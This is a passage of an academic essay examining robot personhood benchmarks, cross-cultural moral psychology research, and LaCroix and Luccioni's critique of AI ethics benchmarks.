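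A child's judgement counts as moral if the child extends it to other societies, and as conventional otherwise. Researchers can test this in a weaker or a stricter way. In the weaker version, the interviewer asks about a child in China who pushes another child off a swing. In the stricter version, the interviewer adds that this is how children in China do things. Kahn and colleagues defend the criterion because, they say, universality is part of what makes a claim moral and not just self-serving. For example, someone who says it is wrong for a country at war to torture prisoners must accept that this applies to their own country too.

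Turiel's criterion is the clearest case of a universal assumption among the four criteria, but the assumption concerns the form of moral judgements. A researcher can use the criterion without believing that shutting a robot in a closet is wrong, in Japan or anywhere else. Still, suppose a girl believes that people where she lives wrong a robot by shutting it away, because they have brought it up as one of the family, but that people elsewhere who treat robots as furniture do it no wrong. Her judgement is not a moral one under this criterion, so researchers would undercount relativists who care about robots.

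### Can a robot pass by conforming?

The premise that a robot passes by behaving as the standard requires is false for the privacy and accountability benchmarks, because these apply only when a robot seems to intrude on someone or do wrong.

The charge that the benchmarks measure conformity is closer to the truth about reciprocity. Simple obedience would not meet that benchmark, but a programmer could script Jessie's refusal, its suggestion of taking turns and its pleasure at playing go fish, and Sam would still learn to compromise with it. Kahn and colleagues set aside whether robots can actually feel or share anything, which is reasonable because they are studying how such a robot affects Sam's moral development. Anyone who took the same card game as evidence that Jessie is a person could be accused of mistaking conformity for personhood.

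The benchmark of intrinsic moral value is open to a similar objection. If Daniel agrees to stay home with his robot after the burglary, the robot may have persuaded him merely by saying what a frightened friend would say. His two weeks at home are good evidence that he values the robot, but they don't show whether it was afraid.

### The ruthless dictator

At the end of their 2007 article, Kahn and colleagues write that a ruthless dictator may do poorly on such benchmarks as intrinsic moral value, privacy, reciprocity and authenticity of relation, but is still a person. They conclude that the benchmarks are "teleological characterizations of what is possible in human existence" rather than minimal requirements of personhood. That is, the benchmarks describe what human life can be at its best.

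Kahn and colleagues do not mention MacDorman and Cowley's earlier criticism in this passage, and nothing in the example shows whether they were answering it. The two groups were in contact, however, since Kahn and MacDorman together edited *Psychological Benchmarks of Human–Robot Interaction* (2007), the journal special issue in which the article appeared. Kahn and colleagues also name authenticity of relation, which was not among the six benchmarks of the conference version, so at least that detail dates from after the conference, though the example itself may be older.

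The example of the dictator shows that doing well on the benchmarks is not necessary for being a person. The charge of conformity is that doing well is not sufficient either, since a robot might get excellent results on every benchmark and still not be a person, and the example does not rule this out. The charge does not apply to Kahn and colleagues, because they never claimed that a robot with good results would be a person.

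The example helps them less against the charge about universals, and may even make their position harder to defend. A minimum condition for personhood can require very little, such as having a point of view. An ideal of human life at its best has to include more, and people who agree on who is a person may disagree about what a good life includes. A monk under a vow of obedience might consider the autonomous thinker of Kohlberg's last stage a poor ideal. Calling the benchmarks ideals therefore changes the question from whose idea of a person they use to whose idea of a good life they use.

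The example also uses the benchmarks differently from the rest of the article. Elsewhere, the benchmark of intrinsic moral value concerns whether people value a robot for its own sake. The dictator presumably does badly because he does not value other people or violates their privacy, so here the benchmarks measure his own conduct. If researchers assessed robots this way, a considerate robot would do well because of its conduct, and the charge of conformity would apply after all. Kahn and colleagues also hope that the right group of benchmarks will help to show "what constitutes essential features of being human", a phrase that had already appeared in 2006. A reader who took "essential" to mean that no human being can lack these features would have some excuse for treating the list as a definition.

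### A hermit, a man without friends and a companion program

The relationship benchmark needs a similar defence. A hermit who has lived alone in the mountains for thirty years is clearly still a person. MacDorman and Cowley ask for the ability to sustain long-term relationships, so she may pass because she could keep a friend if she returned. She also became who she is among other people before she left.

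Clocksin could include her in another way, because he counts relationships with supernatural beings, fictional characters and the dead. One of his examples is the android in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* that treats the sun as a benevolent being. On this view, a hermit who prays every day has a very long relationship. But the other party need not answer, or even exist, so we can infer little about what goes on between the two just from how long the relationship has lasted.

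A man who cannot keep friends is a harder case, because he lacks the ability itself. He may forget people within days or turn every acquaintance into an enemy. Clocksin answers that a benchmark is not a criterion. People who cannot or do not engage in long-term relationships are no less persons, because moral convention treats human beings as persons by default, whatever their abilities. Kahn and colleagues argue in much the same way about the dictator.

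Treating humans as persons by default leaves humans and robots on unequal terms. The friendless man is still a person if he fails, whereas a robot with the same inability would not count as one. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of defining persons without favouring our own species. A defender could say that the default reflects what we already know about human beings and doesn't imply that they are superior, or could extend the default to robots. But if robots were also persons by default, the benchmark would do little to determine whether a robot is a person.

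The opposite difficulty is a program that passes too easily. Suppose a widower talks to a companion program every evening for five years. It remembers his wife's name, adapts to his moods, and never gets bored. If length were enough, this would be a better relationship than most people have. The prerequisites help here because a program that becomes whatever he likes has hardly constructed an identity of its own, and one that befriends every user does not discriminate in forming friendships.

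A designer who knew this could give the program a few fixed opinions and have it turn some customers away. An evaluator who looked only at its behaviour would find all the prerequisites in place. To tell whether the program had formed its preferences through its own dealings with people, the evaluator would have to examine how it acquired them. MacDorman and Cowley's account of how a body becomes a person implies that this history matters, but an evaluator cannot learn it from the number of years a relationship has lasted.

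The widower may also be supplying both sides of the interaction. Jones discusses a scene at a University of California, San Diego preschool, where researchers had installed a robot called RUBI. The robot was switched off. When a two-year-old approached it with a toy pizza, the principal investigator moved its hand and said "Thank you!" for it in a high-pitched voice. Morana Alač and her co-authors, who first analysed the scene, concluded that the group's joint activity had turned the robot into an actor. Jones replies that RUBI did not become a social being, just as the toy did not become a real pizza.

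They disagree over whether being social is a product of the whole interaction or something each participant must bring to it. Jones requires a participant to be able to take a personal stance and have others recognise it as one. Her requirement is the safer choice for the relationship benchmark, because without it a machine could pass through the person's devotion alone, contributing nothing itself. *Can machines be people* also sets a higher bar, requiring machines to be capable of "a much richer, subtler, and more complex range of relationships" than the original Turing test involved.

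### Conformity to local norms

MacDorman and Cowley's approach has an advantage over a fixed list of norms. If norms grow within relationships, an evaluator can let the people in each relationship decide what a good friend does, instead of applying an outside standard. But the robot still has to meet someone's standard, or the relationship will end.

An older work that Clocksin discusses shows how specific to one community such standards can be. Aelred of Rievaulx, a monk who wrote about spiritual friendship around 1160, held that friendship begins with choosing and testing a friend and can last only among good people. Slander, pride, treachery or the betrayal of secrets could destroy it, but anger or a bitter word should not. The rules of his order governed friendships in the monastery and prohibited physical intimacy. A robot that kept its friends there for twenty years would have conformed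 to a demanding local code, but people elsewhere might find the same conduct cold.

Clocksin's model allows friends to disagree. Each agent has a "precept", which is its own position, and an "accept", which is the range of positions it tolerates in others, so an agent whose favourite colour is red can be friends with one that prefers blue. The model also separates how important an agent says honesty is from how much honesty affects its decisions, so an agent can claim to value honesty highly and still cheat when it suits. Its friends see what it professes first, and may take years to discover how it behaves.

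Building such agents brings moral universals back in, although the test they are built for was supposed to do without them. Clocksin takes the agents' values largely from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys across many cultures led him to ten basic values, among them benevolence, tradition and conformity. Schwartz considered including spirituality but left it out because it did not have a consistent meaning across cultures. His method is more careful than assuming that everyone shares the designer's values, but it is still a search for universal values.

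Clocksin also answers the charge of conformity. He considers personhood a performance, not an ontological category, though he doesn't mean that the performance is insincere. An android would be a person if its programmers enabled it to perform a personhood that others recognise. On this view, it makes no sense to complain that a robot only behaves like a person, because there is no further fact about whether it is one. But recognition then depends on what the people around the robot expect of a person, so his answer makes local norms more important.

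Someone who rejects Clocksin's view will worry that a robot can last longest by pleasing its owner. If Louis would get rid of any robot that told his family about his falls, only one that keeps quiet will stay for ten years, whether it does so out of loyalty or because somebody disconnected the alert. Jessie's refusal to play Sam's game counts in its favour under the reciprocity benchmark, but under a test of duration, a robot that refuses risks being replaced. An evaluator could allow for this by looking at what happens after a disagreement. If Louis's robot tells him that it will call for help the next time he cannot get up, and he is furious but keeps it anyway, the following years are better evidence of a relationship between two parties than ten years of silence, although a designer could also script occasional quarrels.

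## What it means to presuppose a universal moral standard

The charge that tests of machine morality assume a universal moral standard is hard to assess because "universal" has several meanings. An evaluator can presuppose a universal standard in one sense without presupposing one in the others.

### Four senses of "universal"

Traffic rules help to separate the senses of presupposing a universal standard, since hardly anyone thinks either side of the road is the right one to drive on apart from convention.

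Universalizability is a feature of judgements. Someone who judges that a driver ought to keep left must judge the same about every driver in a relevantly similar situation. This allows for local variety, because the situation can include the local law. The rule "keep to the side the local law prescribes" applies to all drivers, but requires them to keep left in London and right in Paris. Universalizability differs from asking "What if everybody did that?" Nobody would be worse off if everybody on earth drove on the left, but that doesn't justify one driver doing so in Paris.

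A norm is culturally universal if every society has it, which anthropologists and psychologists can investigate. A standard is objective if it is correct whatever anyone thinks, and moral realists believe some moral standards are objective. Every society could share a mistaken norm, so a culturally universal norm is not necessarily objective.

A test has a common scoring key if examiners mark everybody by the same rules. For example, a British driving examiner marks down every candidate who drives on the right. The examiner need not believe that keeping left is objectively correct, or that other countries do it. If Parliament changed the law, the examiner would mark by the new rule.

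| Sense | Claim about a carer who knows a patient's secret | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universalizability | If this carer must keep the secret, so must any carer in a relevantly similar situation | Two cases alike in every relevant respect that call for different judgements |
| Cultural universality | Every society expects carers to keep such secrets | A society that does not |
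| Objectivity | Carers ought to keep such secrets even if everyone thinks otherwise | A philosophical argument, since no survey could settle it |
| Common scoring key | Evaluators mark down every robot that reveals such a secret | Evidence that they mark some robots by other rules |

The examiner's only mistake is concluding too much from the test. Suppose a Parisian who has driven safely for thirty years keeps to the right during a driving test in Leeds. She should not get a British licence that day, but it would be absurd to conclude that she cannot drive. Similarly, an evaluator can test Louis's robot against one nursing service's confidentiality rules and report how well it follows them. An evaluator who reports that the robot "respects privacy", without saying by whose rules, is open to the critics' charge of presupposing a universal standard.

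### Kohlberg's stages

The developmental psychology behind the benchmarks includes universal claims in more than one of these senses. Lawrence Kohlberg distinguished six stages of moral reasoning, and classified people by their reasons rather than their verdicts. For example, people at different stages might all say that Louis's robot should keep quiet about his falls, but for different reasons. Someone at stage 1 or 2 thinks about punishment and personal interest, and might say that Louis would otherwise switch the robot off. Someone at stage 3 or 4 thinks about what others expect and what the social order requires, and might say that the law protects medical information. Someone at stage 5 or 6 might appeal to respect for Louis's choices, and keep to that principle even if the law changed.

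According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, researchers in this tradition expect similar patterns everywhere because children learn by trial and error in their dealings with others, and because human motives and basic social institutions are similar across cultures. These researchers do not think that genes fix the stages.

John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries is the best-known test of this expectation. *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter that draws on Snarey and on work from 2007, reports that people in different cultures seem to go through the stages in the same order but at different rates. It is more doubtful that the highest level is universal, because that level ranks individual principles above social tradition and law, which is hard to reconcile with the values of more collectivist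 cultures. Critics also object that Kohlberg built the theory on interviews with white males from the American Midwest.

Beyond a common order of stages, Kohlberg claimed that his theory was universally valid and that the evidence was consistent with ethical nonrelativity, the view that moral standards do not merely vary with culture. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, judged that the data then available met the criteria for a strict sequence of stages across cultures. But a common sequence of development does not show that the later stages are morally better. For example, children everywhere presumably become better liars as they grow up, but this does not make skilled lying a moral achievement.

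Some cross-cultural psychologists argue that Kohlberg's scoring manual tends to overlook ideas of divinity and spirituality, which are fundamental to morality in many communities. If a devout woman says that a carer must keep secrets because a confidence is sacred, a scorer may find nothing in the manual that matches her reason, or may treat it as mere obedience to authority. Her low score would then reflect a gap in the manual used to score everyone, and that gap would be a fault whether or not morality is objective.

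### Moral and conventional rules

Elliot Turiel distinguishes morality from convention without relying on Kohlberg's higher stages. He uses two tests, rule contingency and generalizability. Rule contingency is whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it, and generalizability is whether it would still be wrong somewhere with different customs. American children's answers separate bullying from using a teacher's first name. Researchers also record the children's reasons, which typically concern welfare, fairness or rights for bullying and common practice for first names.

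Generalizability is stricter than universalizability, which only requires treating like cases alike. A girl who objects to shutting a robot away only where people have raised it as one of the family meets that requirement, since she considers the upbringing relevant. Her judgement still counts as conventional because it does not generalize.

The distinction is also the basis of the conventionality benchmark. Kahn and colleagues describe a study by their co-author Nathan Freier in which children watched an experimenter mistreat an animated software character in two ways. The experimenter broke a convention by drawing triangles in tic-tac-toe, and committed a moral wrong by calling the character names. Freier then interviewed the children to learn whether they distinguished the two acts as they would among humans.

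The wider research programme also includes a claim of cultural universality. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises the position. Researchers hold that people regard breaches of moral rules as serious, independent of authority and wrong everywhere, and justify these rules by harm, justice or rights, while they regard breaches of conventional rules as less serious, dependent on authority and local. They also hold that, in all cultures and from an early age, acts involving harm, injustice or violated rights evoke the moral pattern and other breaches evoke the conventional one. Researchers had found the pattern in children as young as three and a half and in people of many nationalities and religions.

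### Offences without victims

In *Culture and moral development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller challenged the claim that morality everywhere concerns harm, justice and rights. They interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian participants came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, and the American ones from Jewish and Christian families. The researchers based their procedure on Turiel's, but did fieldwork first so that their list of transgressions would include some that mattered locally, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Many people in Bhubaneswar treated such acts as moral wrongs, whereas an American might see them as matters of diet or grooming.

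*Culture and moral development* is the first chapter of *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987), to which Turiel also contributed. Turiel and his colleagues held that particular rules vary but that moral issues in all cultures involve harm, rights or justice. Shweder and his colleagues argued that the moral domain is wider than this in many cultures.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to decide between them with stories about offensive but victimless acts. In one, somebody privately cleans a toilet with the national flag. The 360 participants were adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States. College students at elite universities considered these acts matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, moralized about them,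 and their emotional reactions predicted their judgements better than their views about harm did.

Haidt later noted that social class within each country made much more difference than the country did. This complicates the critics' view that one society is imposing its standards on another. People who design tests of machines have usually been to university, and they may agree more with students abroad than with poorer people in their own city about which questions are moral ones.

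Other results concern Turiel's standard examples. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Mordecai Nisan tested children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. The children's responses to every transgression, including calling a teacher by his first name, fit most of the moral pattern. In a 1993 study that Turiel co-wrote, Orthodox Jewish children in the United States judged several religious rules to be independent of authority, although the rules did not concern harm, justice or rights.

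These findings matter for the closet study with Robovie. If a child had objected that treating a guest that way is disgraceful, whether or not the guest minds, the researchers would not have counted that reason as moral.

### Harm that people excuse

Kelly and colleagues tested the other half of the claim, that harmful acts reliably produce the moral pattern. They pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were schoolyard examples, such as pulling hair or pushing a child off a swing. Researchers had used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Gilbert Harman had suggested that people might not apply some serious moral rules, including the rule against slavery, to distant times and societies.

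The study took place online with 1,635 adults, of whom 16.1% lived outside the United States. Each participant read two versions of one scenario, which differed in time, place or what the authorities permitted, and said of each whether the act was OK. Six of the nine scenarios concerned harm and authority:

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when authorities did not forbid it | Said it was OK when they did |
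|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Time and place also affected participants' judgments. Many thought it was OK for an officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago but not in 2004. Eleven percent accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome, and seven percent accepted it in the American South.

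The figures show that harm alone does not guarantee the moral pattern, but not that the pattern is rare. Most participants judged four of the six acts in the table unacceptable even when nobody had forbidden them, and for hair-pulling, a traditional schoolyard example, the share was 86%. The difference between the two settings for slavery was statistically significant but small, and the great majority rejected slavery in both.

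Permission can also change what participants are judging. A sergeant who abuses trainees after his superiors have forbidden it is also disobeying orders, and recruits who knew that simulated interrogations were rough might have accepted them as part of the training. A participant who said that whipping was OK 300 years ago may have been excusing an officer who knew no better rather than denying that the sailor had a complaint. The order in which participants read the two versions affected their answers to most scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this. Because the participants were mostly American volunteers, the study is better evidence of how people judge other societies than of how people in those societies judge.

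### Replies from Turiel's side

One reply is that much moral disagreement reflects different beliefs about the facts. Wainryb, who works in Turiel's tradition, reports in *Moral Development in Culture* (2005) that children and adults judge an act partly by their understanding of the relevant facts. If a son in Bhubaneswar believes that cutting his hair will hurt his dead father's soul, he condemns it for the same kind of reason that a Chicagoan condemns hitting someone. The two disagree about souls but may agree that harming one's father is wrong.

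It is less clear whether this covers the flag in the toilet, since emotion predicted judgements there better than harm did. But Royzman and colleagues (2011) cite an earlier experiment of their own in which concerns about harm, broadly understood, best predicted whether people moralized about spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings, both standard examples of "harm-free" offences. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, also reject the idea of harmless wrongs. They account for cultural and political differences by arguing that people vary in what they perceive as harmful.

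This defence succeeds, but it makes the claim that all societies condemn harm less useful to anyone designing a test. If offending a soul, a flag or a nation can count as harm, the claim is more likely to be true. But evaluators in Chicago and Bhubaneswar could then agree that a robot should do no harm and still disagree about whether it may cut a mourner's hair.

Wainryb mainly objects to the assumption that each culture has one moral outlook. Psychologists have often described North America and Western Europe as individualistic, with a morality of rights, and much of Asia, Africa and South America as collectivistic, with a morality of duty. She cites a 2002 meta-analysis that found that these differences were neither large nor systematic. Children and adolescents in China and among the Druze, a traditional community in northern Israel, defended freedom of speech and religion as rights that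 did not depend on existing laws. North Americans put obligations or group goals ahead of their own freedom in many situations.

The Druze studies also examined disagreements within families. Male and female participants thought a wife should give way if her husband objected to something she wanted to do, and they explained this by duties and roles. But they thought a wife who objected to her husband's choice should not interfere, and they appealed to his autonomy. Women and girls said that a wife who refused to give way might face divorce, eviction or violence, and many saw the restrictions on them as unfair. Their compliance was therefore poor evidence that they agreed with the norm.

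Wainryb's evidence weakens the critics' premise that societies disagree, since it shows that people disagree within societies as well as between them. But it does not establish a universal rule, because although people in many places want some control over their own lives, how much they get, and from whom, varies. An evaluator who replaced a universal scoring key with one for "Druze values" might adopt only the husbands' answers.

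### LaCroix and Luccioni's argument against ethics benchmarks

The psychologists disagree about what people believe, while a more recent argument concerns what designers of a moral test must assume. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), who had set out the argument in a draft called *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), conclude that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Their argument is about tests that score a machine's answers as right or wrong. It does not apply to most of Kahn and colleagues' benchmarks, which have no right answers in this sense.

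The argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for measuring how well a system performs a task.
2. A benchmark measures ethical performance only if its dataset gives the morally correct decision in each case.
3. Designers who treat the recorded answers as morally correct assume that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and that people can know them.
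4. Moral realism is a contested position, and designers have not earned the right to take it for granted.
5. Therefore, designers are not entitled to say that their benchmark measures how ethical a system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni point out what such a test would measure if moral realism were false, without arguing that it is. Emotivists think that moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, so for them even an ideal benchmark could only measure agreement with people's attitudes. Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to state facts but are all false because there are no objective values, so for them a benchmark has no moral facts to check answers against.

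LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is a self-driving car that a company trains on the public's answers about unavoidable accidents, such as those the Moral Machine survey collected. The car then agrees with the average answer more often than a competitor's car does, and the company advertises it as more ethical. They object that public opinion about what a car should do doesn't establish what it ought to do. The score measures agreement with that opinion, which is only a proxy for being ethical, so buyers may trust the car to be ethical when nobody has tested whether it is.

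They also object to using philosophers' dilemmas as test questions. In one trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one; in another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Utilitarians would act in both cases, followers of Kant would at least refuse to push the man, and most people say they would act only in the first. Philosophers invented such cases to expose these tensions, so they argue that it is a mistake to mark one answer as correct. This is persuasive about dilemmas, but a test designer can leave them out and ask other moral questions, such as whether Louis's robot may empty his bank account, which is hardly a dilemma.

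### Can there be correct answers without realism?

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program might learn right from wrong even if there are no moral facts, just as it can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses and zebras even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns are real and people agree about what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, designers can have accurate data about conventions and preferences but none about morality itself.

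Their reply meets the unicorn objection, but they still infer moral realism too quickly from the existence of correct answers. A relativist could write a scoring key for one society and regard its answers as true there. R. M. Hare, who thought that moral judgements were prescriptions, could have marked a machine by the prescriptions he accepted. In a footnote, LaCroix and Luccioni describe the presupposition differently, as the assumption that "such-and-such normative theory is correct". A normative theory is a view about which acts are right, and people can hold one without being realists; an emotivist, for example, can be a committed utilitarian.

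A designer cannot avoid taking a moral position. Someone who marks "the robot should tell the family" as wrong has taken Louis's side, whatever they think about the nature of moral truth. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one it is meant to support. Designers need not defend moral realism before they write a test, but they should explain which standard they used and why anyone should accept it.

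The five steps also do not show that an ethics benchmark is impossible. If moral realism were true and the designers happened to have the right answers, their test would measure what they said it did, even if they could not prove it.

### The long-tail argument

LaCroix and Luccioni have a second argument that does not depend on whether realism is true. A machine in the real world can meet an unlimited number of situations, and no dataset can include them all. Common situations are easy to collect, but a system in use for long enough will also meet some of the rare ones, known as the long tail. Designers can generate artificial examples or add special rules, but neither solves the problem in general. For example, after Google's photo-tagging software labelled two African Americans as gorillas, the company removed that label, which did not fix errors nobody had yet noticed.

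Unfamiliar situations are more dangerous in ethics than in a game. A chess program in an unfamiliar position may lose, but a care robot tested on hundreds of falls at home might alert the family the first time a man falls while hiding from his violent son, and so put him in more danger.

This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, but it does not make benchmarking ethics impossible. Driving examiners also see only a small sample of road situations, and driving tests are still worth having. LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that examiners rely on what they know about people. A learner who brakes for a child on foot will almost certainly brake for a child in a wheelchair, but what a machine has learned from the first case may not extend to the second. Evaluators should therefore infer less from a machine's score than from a person's. This limitation is unrelated to universal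 standards, since it would apply equally to a robot tested on the rules of a single household.

### Validity relative to a declared standard

A moral test could defensibly make the same kind of claim as the driving test. The moral test's designers could declare a standard, such as the confidentiality code of a Dutch home nursing service, and report how often a robot's disclosures agree with it. The test would be valid relative to that code if the questions covered the situations in which nurses use it and the answer key applied it correctly. Independent nurses could check both. The test would not require moral facts to exist, and the nurses need not think that their code binds anyone in Japan.

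LaCroix and Luccioni accept that designers could perhaps benchmark social conventions, and they say researchers must define "ethical" explicitly before they call a model ethical. They object to tests that measure a convention but are called tests of ethics. But stating a standard explicitly does not make it good. A slaveholding society could have published a clear code for the treatment of slaves and tested overseers against it with complete accuracy. Judging whether the code itself is acceptable requires a reason from outside the test.

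### Whether disagreement counts against realism

Cross-cultural disagreement does not by itself show that there is no objective moral standard, although critics of universal standards often draw that conclusion from it. People also disagreed about the causes of cholera, and one side was right. Some moral disagreement may disappear once people agree about the facts, as in the haircut example, and some may reflect the interests of those who benefit from a norm, as in the quarrels between Druze husbands and wives.

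An anti-realist can answer that doctors had a method for settling their dispute, and that nobody has found a comparable one for ethics. If people who know the same facts and have no personal stake in the outcome still disagree, the simplest explanation may be that there is no right answer. The argument is serious, but the studies of Kohlberg's stages, harmless offences and permitted harms are weak evidence for it because they did not select such people.

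Moral disagreement is a bigger problem for the assumption that designers know the correct answers than for the assumption that correct answers exist. Even if there is an objective truth about what Louis's robot should disclose, a team whose members all went to similar universities has little reason to be confident that its first answer is right. So moral realists have as much reason as relativists to ask who decided which answers the test scores as correct.

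### From ethics to values

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system is aligned with some set of values instead of how ethical it is. They borrow a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the agent's objective differs from what the principal wants, or because one of them has information the other lacks. Whether a system is aligned also depends on who the principal is. A robot that does not report falls may be well aligned with Louis and badly aligned with his family. Since values always belong to somebody, researchers who use this vocabulary have to say which values they mean and whose.

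The proposal also draws attention to the researchers' own values. LaCroix and Luccioni cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues' study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, and 79% had authors with corporate ties. A small group with similar priorities can thus influence what counts as progress before anyone asks people like Louis what they want.

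LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative", so on their view talking about values assumes nothing about objective truth. That is right if "values" means what people care about. A realist and an emotivist can agree that Louis cares about his privacy. But "values" can also mean what is worth caring about, and philosophers disagree about whether that is relative, just as they disagree about ethics. A company that calls its robot "aligned with human values" to reassure customers is relying on the second meaning.

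The change of vocabulary is an improvement because it makes a choice of standard harder to hide, but someone still has to make that choice. Louis values his privacy, his daughters-in-law value knowing that he is safe, and after his next fall the robot will either send the alert or not. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves criticise researchers for concentrating on how to encode values and neglecting to decide which values are appropriate. Deciding that is ethics, so their proposal moves the problem from choosing a test's correct answers to choosing whose values the robot should serve.

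## Cooperation, privacy, accountability and intrinsic value across cultures

Choosing whose values a robot should serve would be easier if people everywhere valued the same things. The four criteria are cooperation (or reciprocity), privacy, moral accountability and intrinsic moral value, and people across cultures agree on some of them more than others.

Societies that share a value may justify it differently. One nurse keeps a patient's secret because it is his to tell, and another because exposing him would shame his family. Societies may also apply the value differently, for instance because they disagree about whether a daughter-in-law is family. Different reasons often lead to the same behaviour, but differences in application are a problem for people who test robots, since they have to mark particular acts as right or wrong. People in two societies could all say that privacy is important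 and still disagree about every question in the test.

### The theory of morality-as-cooperation

Cooperation has the best claim to be a value that everyone shares. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They take these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. The theory concerns situations in which both sides can gain but may fail to, unlike zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, two people looking for each other in a crowd must each guess where the other will go, and when two people could trade favours, either might take one and give nothing back.

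Curry and colleagues describe seven kinds of behaviour that solve problems of cooperation. They predict that people in all societies will consider each of these behaviours morally good, and that no society will consider any of them bad.

| Behaviour | Problem it solves | Moral value | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Relatives share genes, so evolution can favour helping them | Family values | 47 (78%) |
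| Helping one's group | People gain by coordinating but are unsure what others will do | Group loyalty | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | Free riders may take a benefit and give nothing back | Reciprocity | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | Rivals can display their strength instead of fighting to the end | Bravery | 32 (53%) |
| Deferring to superiors | The weaker rival can give way before anyone gets hurt | Respect | 35 (58%) |
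| Dividing disputed resources | Rivals can bargain over something divisible | Fairness | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting prior possession | Rivals can leave a thing with whoever had it first | Property rights | 54 (90%) |

The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, or detailed descriptions of societies. The archive includes a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. It has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.

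After the readers settled their disagreements, 761 paragraphs remained, containing 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval. In 961 of these, people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows the thief is not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs showed that people in Chuuk approve of respecting property.

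### How strong the evidence is

The readers agreed only moderately about whether a paragraph concerned, say, bravery (kappa = 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval, so rereading the same paragraphs would be unlikely to turn up many societies that condemn cooperation.

On the other hand, the instructions made approval easy to find, since a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval. The codebook described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who admired cattle raids on their neighbours would not necessarily be evidence against the theory.

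"Universal" also means less here than one might expect. Curry and colleagues found no society that condemned any of the seven behaviours overall, but in the average society they found approval of only 4.4 of them. They found approval of fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. They point out that the ethnographers were not looking for these values, and that societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them. They also defined fairness narrowly, as dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute, and did not count general praise for sharing. The low figure therefore does not show whether people in the other 51 societies value fairness.

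The theory also allows that people may condemn cooperation when it undermines a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Curry and colleagues similarly explain the exception in Chuuk by saying that a display of dominance outweighed respect for property. Unless researchers can predict which form of cooperation will outweigh another, they can explain away almost any counterexample this way.

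*Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* accepts that universal moral concepts are relevant outside the West, but argues that psychologists who study morality use their theories as guides to finding common patterns and so neglect concepts specific to one context. Curry and colleagues looked for seven values they had chosen beforehand. They also came across hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect, but did not record how widely people valued these.

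### Morality beyond cooperation

In a comment on the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that morality covers more than cooperation. He wrote that people everywhere care how others treat the dead, and that their outrage at a man for having sex with a pig has little to do with his being a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented, gave the example of the Indian norm against killing cows, which they said does nothing to regulate cooperation and has caused great suffering. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which other psychologists connect with a moral value of purity.

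Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust only when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, as when careless disposal of a corpse puts others at risk of infection. They admit that sexual morality is poorly understood and that their theory may not explain all of it. Their account of corpses also seems incomplete, because people object to mocking a dead body even when the body poses no health risk. A robot could therefore score perfectly on cooperation and still outrage a family by the way it moved a relative's body.

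Bloom also asked what would refute the theory, since some anarchists reject deference to superiors and some utilitarians deny that relatives have a special claim on us. Curry and colleagues answer that they searched for societies with such views and found none, so these people are outliers. That answer is fair if the theory is about what societies generally approve of. But an evaluator who wants a standard that applies to everyone cannot dismiss the anarchist because few people agree with him.

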